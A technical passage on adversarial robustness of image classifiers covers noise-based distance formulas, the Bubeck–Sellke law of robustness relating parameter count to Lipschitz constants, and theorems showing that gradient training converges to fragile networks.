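A network with a 0.01% error rate in noise makes a hundred times fewer errors than one with a 1% error rate, but its boundary is only 60% further away. An attacker with a budget of 0.26/255 would still succeed against both. To put the boundary beyond a budget of 4/255, the network would need an error rate in this noise with more than 800 zeros after the decimal point. Scale can therefore improve average robustness a lot while barely improving worst-case robustness, even if the same boundary determines both.

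Real gains in robustness to noise are also much smaller than a hundredfold. Training on Instagram images and then widening the network lowered the error of Orhan's ResNeXts on corrupted images by about a third. If the decision boundary is flat, cutting errors from 1% to 0.7% moves it only about 6% farther away. A difference of that size would not show up at Orhan's perturbation budget of 15/255. It would also be hard to detect in the tests by Shao and colleagues, who used a budget of 0.26/255, 1,000 test images and one training run per model size.

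Ford and colleagues checked the formula on five networks. Three used the same CIFAR-10 architecture, one with standard training, one trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one with standard training and one trained on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified image. Most distances were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

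Individual images can depart from the formula much more. On a photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of the copies. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that label, and a targeted attack found it at 0.189. An untargeted attack found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat-boundary model may predict the typical distance in one direction while the boundary is much closer in another.

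A related result holds for boundaries of any shape. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on the noisy copies, half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mistake. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least probability that can lie within a set distance of a region of known probability. A flat boundary is the best case. The guarantee covers only the noisy copies, and a clean photograph could in principle be much further from any mistake.

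Robustness to small adversarial changes does not always come with robustness to noise. On MNIST handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small pixel changes but was less accurate than a standard-trained one under noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ (78.2% against 96.9%). The adversarially trained network had probably learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but fails under large ones. Rounding works on black-and-white digits but has no obvious equivalent for photographs.

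### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result that, unlike those above, depends strongly on the number of parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of L2 change in its input, over all possible inputs. A small constant guarantees that small changes in the input have small effects on the output.

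Suppose a function with $p$ parameters has to fit $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and the labels contain some noise, meaning variation that the inputs do not determine. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of that noise. If the function's average squared error on the training examples is below the noise level $s^2$ by a margin $\gamma$, then with high probability

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

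up to constants and logarithms. Merely fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, whereas fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. In high dimensions, the outputs of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so it rarely returns both +1 and −1 on random inputs. The chance that it matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like roughly $e^{p}$ functions, ignoring logarithms. For any of them to be reasonably likely to fit the labels, $p$ has to be at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law, that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

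ImageNet has 1.28 million training images with 150,528 inputs each, so $nd$ is about 193 billion. Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is 44 for a network with 100 million parameters, 4.4 for one with 10 billion and 1 for one with 193 billion. These figures assume that images are scaled to a typical norm of about 1 and that outputs lie between −1 and 1.

The law depends on several conditions:

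- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the clustering property used in the proof, or come from a mixture of groups that each satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other data.
- The labels are noisy, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level. Stopping the training earlier avoids the conclusion.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and the output changes smoothly as they change.
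- The error is squared error, and distances are in the L2 norm. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version holds for L-infinity, but they did not prove it.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives a version with explicit constants, in which the square root is multiplied by $\gamma/512$. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, this factor reduces the 44 to less than 0.09, and the logarithm lowers it further. The proven law therefore puts no useful limit on today's ImageNet networks. Its value is in showing how the limit changes with $n$, $d$ and $p$.

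Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from real networks, a comparison they call "highly speculative". Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained MNIST networks of increasing size, and robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then reached 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, the law implies that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion. They suggested that existing networks might simply be too small to be robust on ImageNet.

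That estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assumed to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. For the 1.28 million images of the usual training set, the same assumption gives about 2 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet images vary in only about 40 independent ways, which would lower the requirement to about 50 million. Swin-L and ViT-L have several times that many parameters and are still not robust after standard training. They warn, however, that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions, so the models' lack of robustness does not refute the law.

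### Why enough parameters are not enough

The law limits how smooth a small network can be, but it doesn't imply that a large network will be as smooth as its size allows. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth function to fit the data, but their function stores every training image and returns its label near that image and zero elsewhere. It would be useless on new photographs, and there is no reason to think ordinary training would produce anything like it.

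The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real photograph. A network could have a large Lipschitz constant and still be nearly flat around most pictures. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore does not imply near-zero robust accuracy, even for a small network.

Training may not find the smoothest function that a network's size allows. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a network with two layers of weights and $k$ hidden units needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{n/k}$ to fit $n$ training points. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) describes training such networks at several widths with a penalty, absent from standard training, that pushed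 them towards smoother solutions. The lower limit fell as the networks grew wider, but the measured constant stayed near 5. Smoother networks may exist at those widths, because the penalty measured smoothness only indirectly and the optimisation stopped short of its true minimum.

*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) derives an expected Lipschitz constant that falls as a network gets wider, which suggests greater robustness, and under some conditions rises as it gets deeper. The derivation relies on theory for infinitely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training, whereas real classifiers change their weights substantially to learn features. Kurakin and colleagues found no steady gain in robustness when they widened a standard-trained Inception v3.

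### Which solution training picks

Many different settings of the parameters fit the same training images, some robust and some fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that in some cases gradient training picks a fragile one although a robust one exists. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Once such a network gets every training label right, further training mostly scales its parameters up. Earlier mathematical work had shown that their proportions then settle at a candidate solution (a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum) of

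$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i$$

In words, training favours small parameters that still classify every example with a fixed margin.

Their worked example shows how this goes wrong. Take $d$ training inputs, where input $i$ has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in coordinate $i$ and zero everywhere else. Half of the inputs have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks classify them all correctly, with an output of exactly +1 or −1:

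$$f_{\text{robust}}(x) = \sum_{j} y_j \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{2x_j}{\sqrt{d}} - 1\Big), \qquad f_{\text{fragile}}(x) = \sum_{j} y_j \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)$$

In the robust network, each hidden unit has a threshold that filters out small values, so changing a label takes a perturbation with an L2 length of at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, or 50 when $d$ is 10,000. The fragile network has smaller weights and no thresholds, so it scores better on the objective. An attacker can change the label of a +1 input by adding $4/\sqrt{d}$ to every coordinate that belongs to the other class. Each of the $d/2$ corresponding units then contributes only $-4/d$, but, as in the linear argument, these small contributions all have the same sign. They add up to −2, which moves the output from +1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of 2.8, however large $d$ is.

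Under the general theorem, which holds for any width, one perturbation, added or subtracted according to the class, changes the predicted label of every training example. The theorem's main limitation is dataset size, since for random inputs it covers only about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. It also does not cover examples outside the training set.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks with between 100 and 8,000 hidden units on as many random inputs as there were input dimensions. The smallest perturbation that changed the predicted labels was almost the same at every width. In separate runs at a fixed width, the effect persisted with many more examples than the theorem allows. The training labels in all these experiments were random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalize to new inputs.

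*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed that limitation. Its data form $k$ well-separated clusters, each with one label, and the training set can be very large. With enough examples to cover every cluster, the trained network classifies new points correctly at any width. A perturbation of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, which shrinks as the number of clusters grows, still changes its answers, although another network of the same kind withstands anything smaller than $\sqrt{d}/8$.

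The two networks differ in robustness because, near any given point, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of one cluster, while the trained network responds to all $k$ directions. When the clusters are tight, even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would be more robust than the trained network. *Feature Averaging* (2024), a follow-up to this work, argues that averaging features in this way is a key cause of fragility in deep networks.

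These theorems match observations of real classifiers and explain how accuracy on new images can improve without any gain in robustness, and why one perturbation often fools several networks. Frei and colleagues contrast their results with the law of robustness, noting that the training method can prevent a network from reaching a robust solution even when it has far more parameters than it needs.

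It is unclear how far the theorems apply to ImageNet networks. They cover two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data until the loss is nearly zero and attacked with L2 perturbations. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$ in their experiments, whereas the standard-trained Inception v3 that Ford and colleagues used still got 8.5% of its training images wrong. Very long training does seem to harm robustness in less artificial settings. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks past the lowest loss on held-out images, accuracy still rose slightly but the networks became much easier to attack. Nakkiran's network for black and white pictures also lost its robustness with longer training.

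Adversarial training gives the clearest evidence that capacity is not the only obstacle. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin-L kept 62.3% accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255, while the same architecture keeps almost none after standard training. A network of that size can therefore be fairly robust, but standard training does not make it so. The robust version was also less accurate on ordinary photographs, so matching the standard model's accuracy while staying robust may still require more parameters, more data or both.
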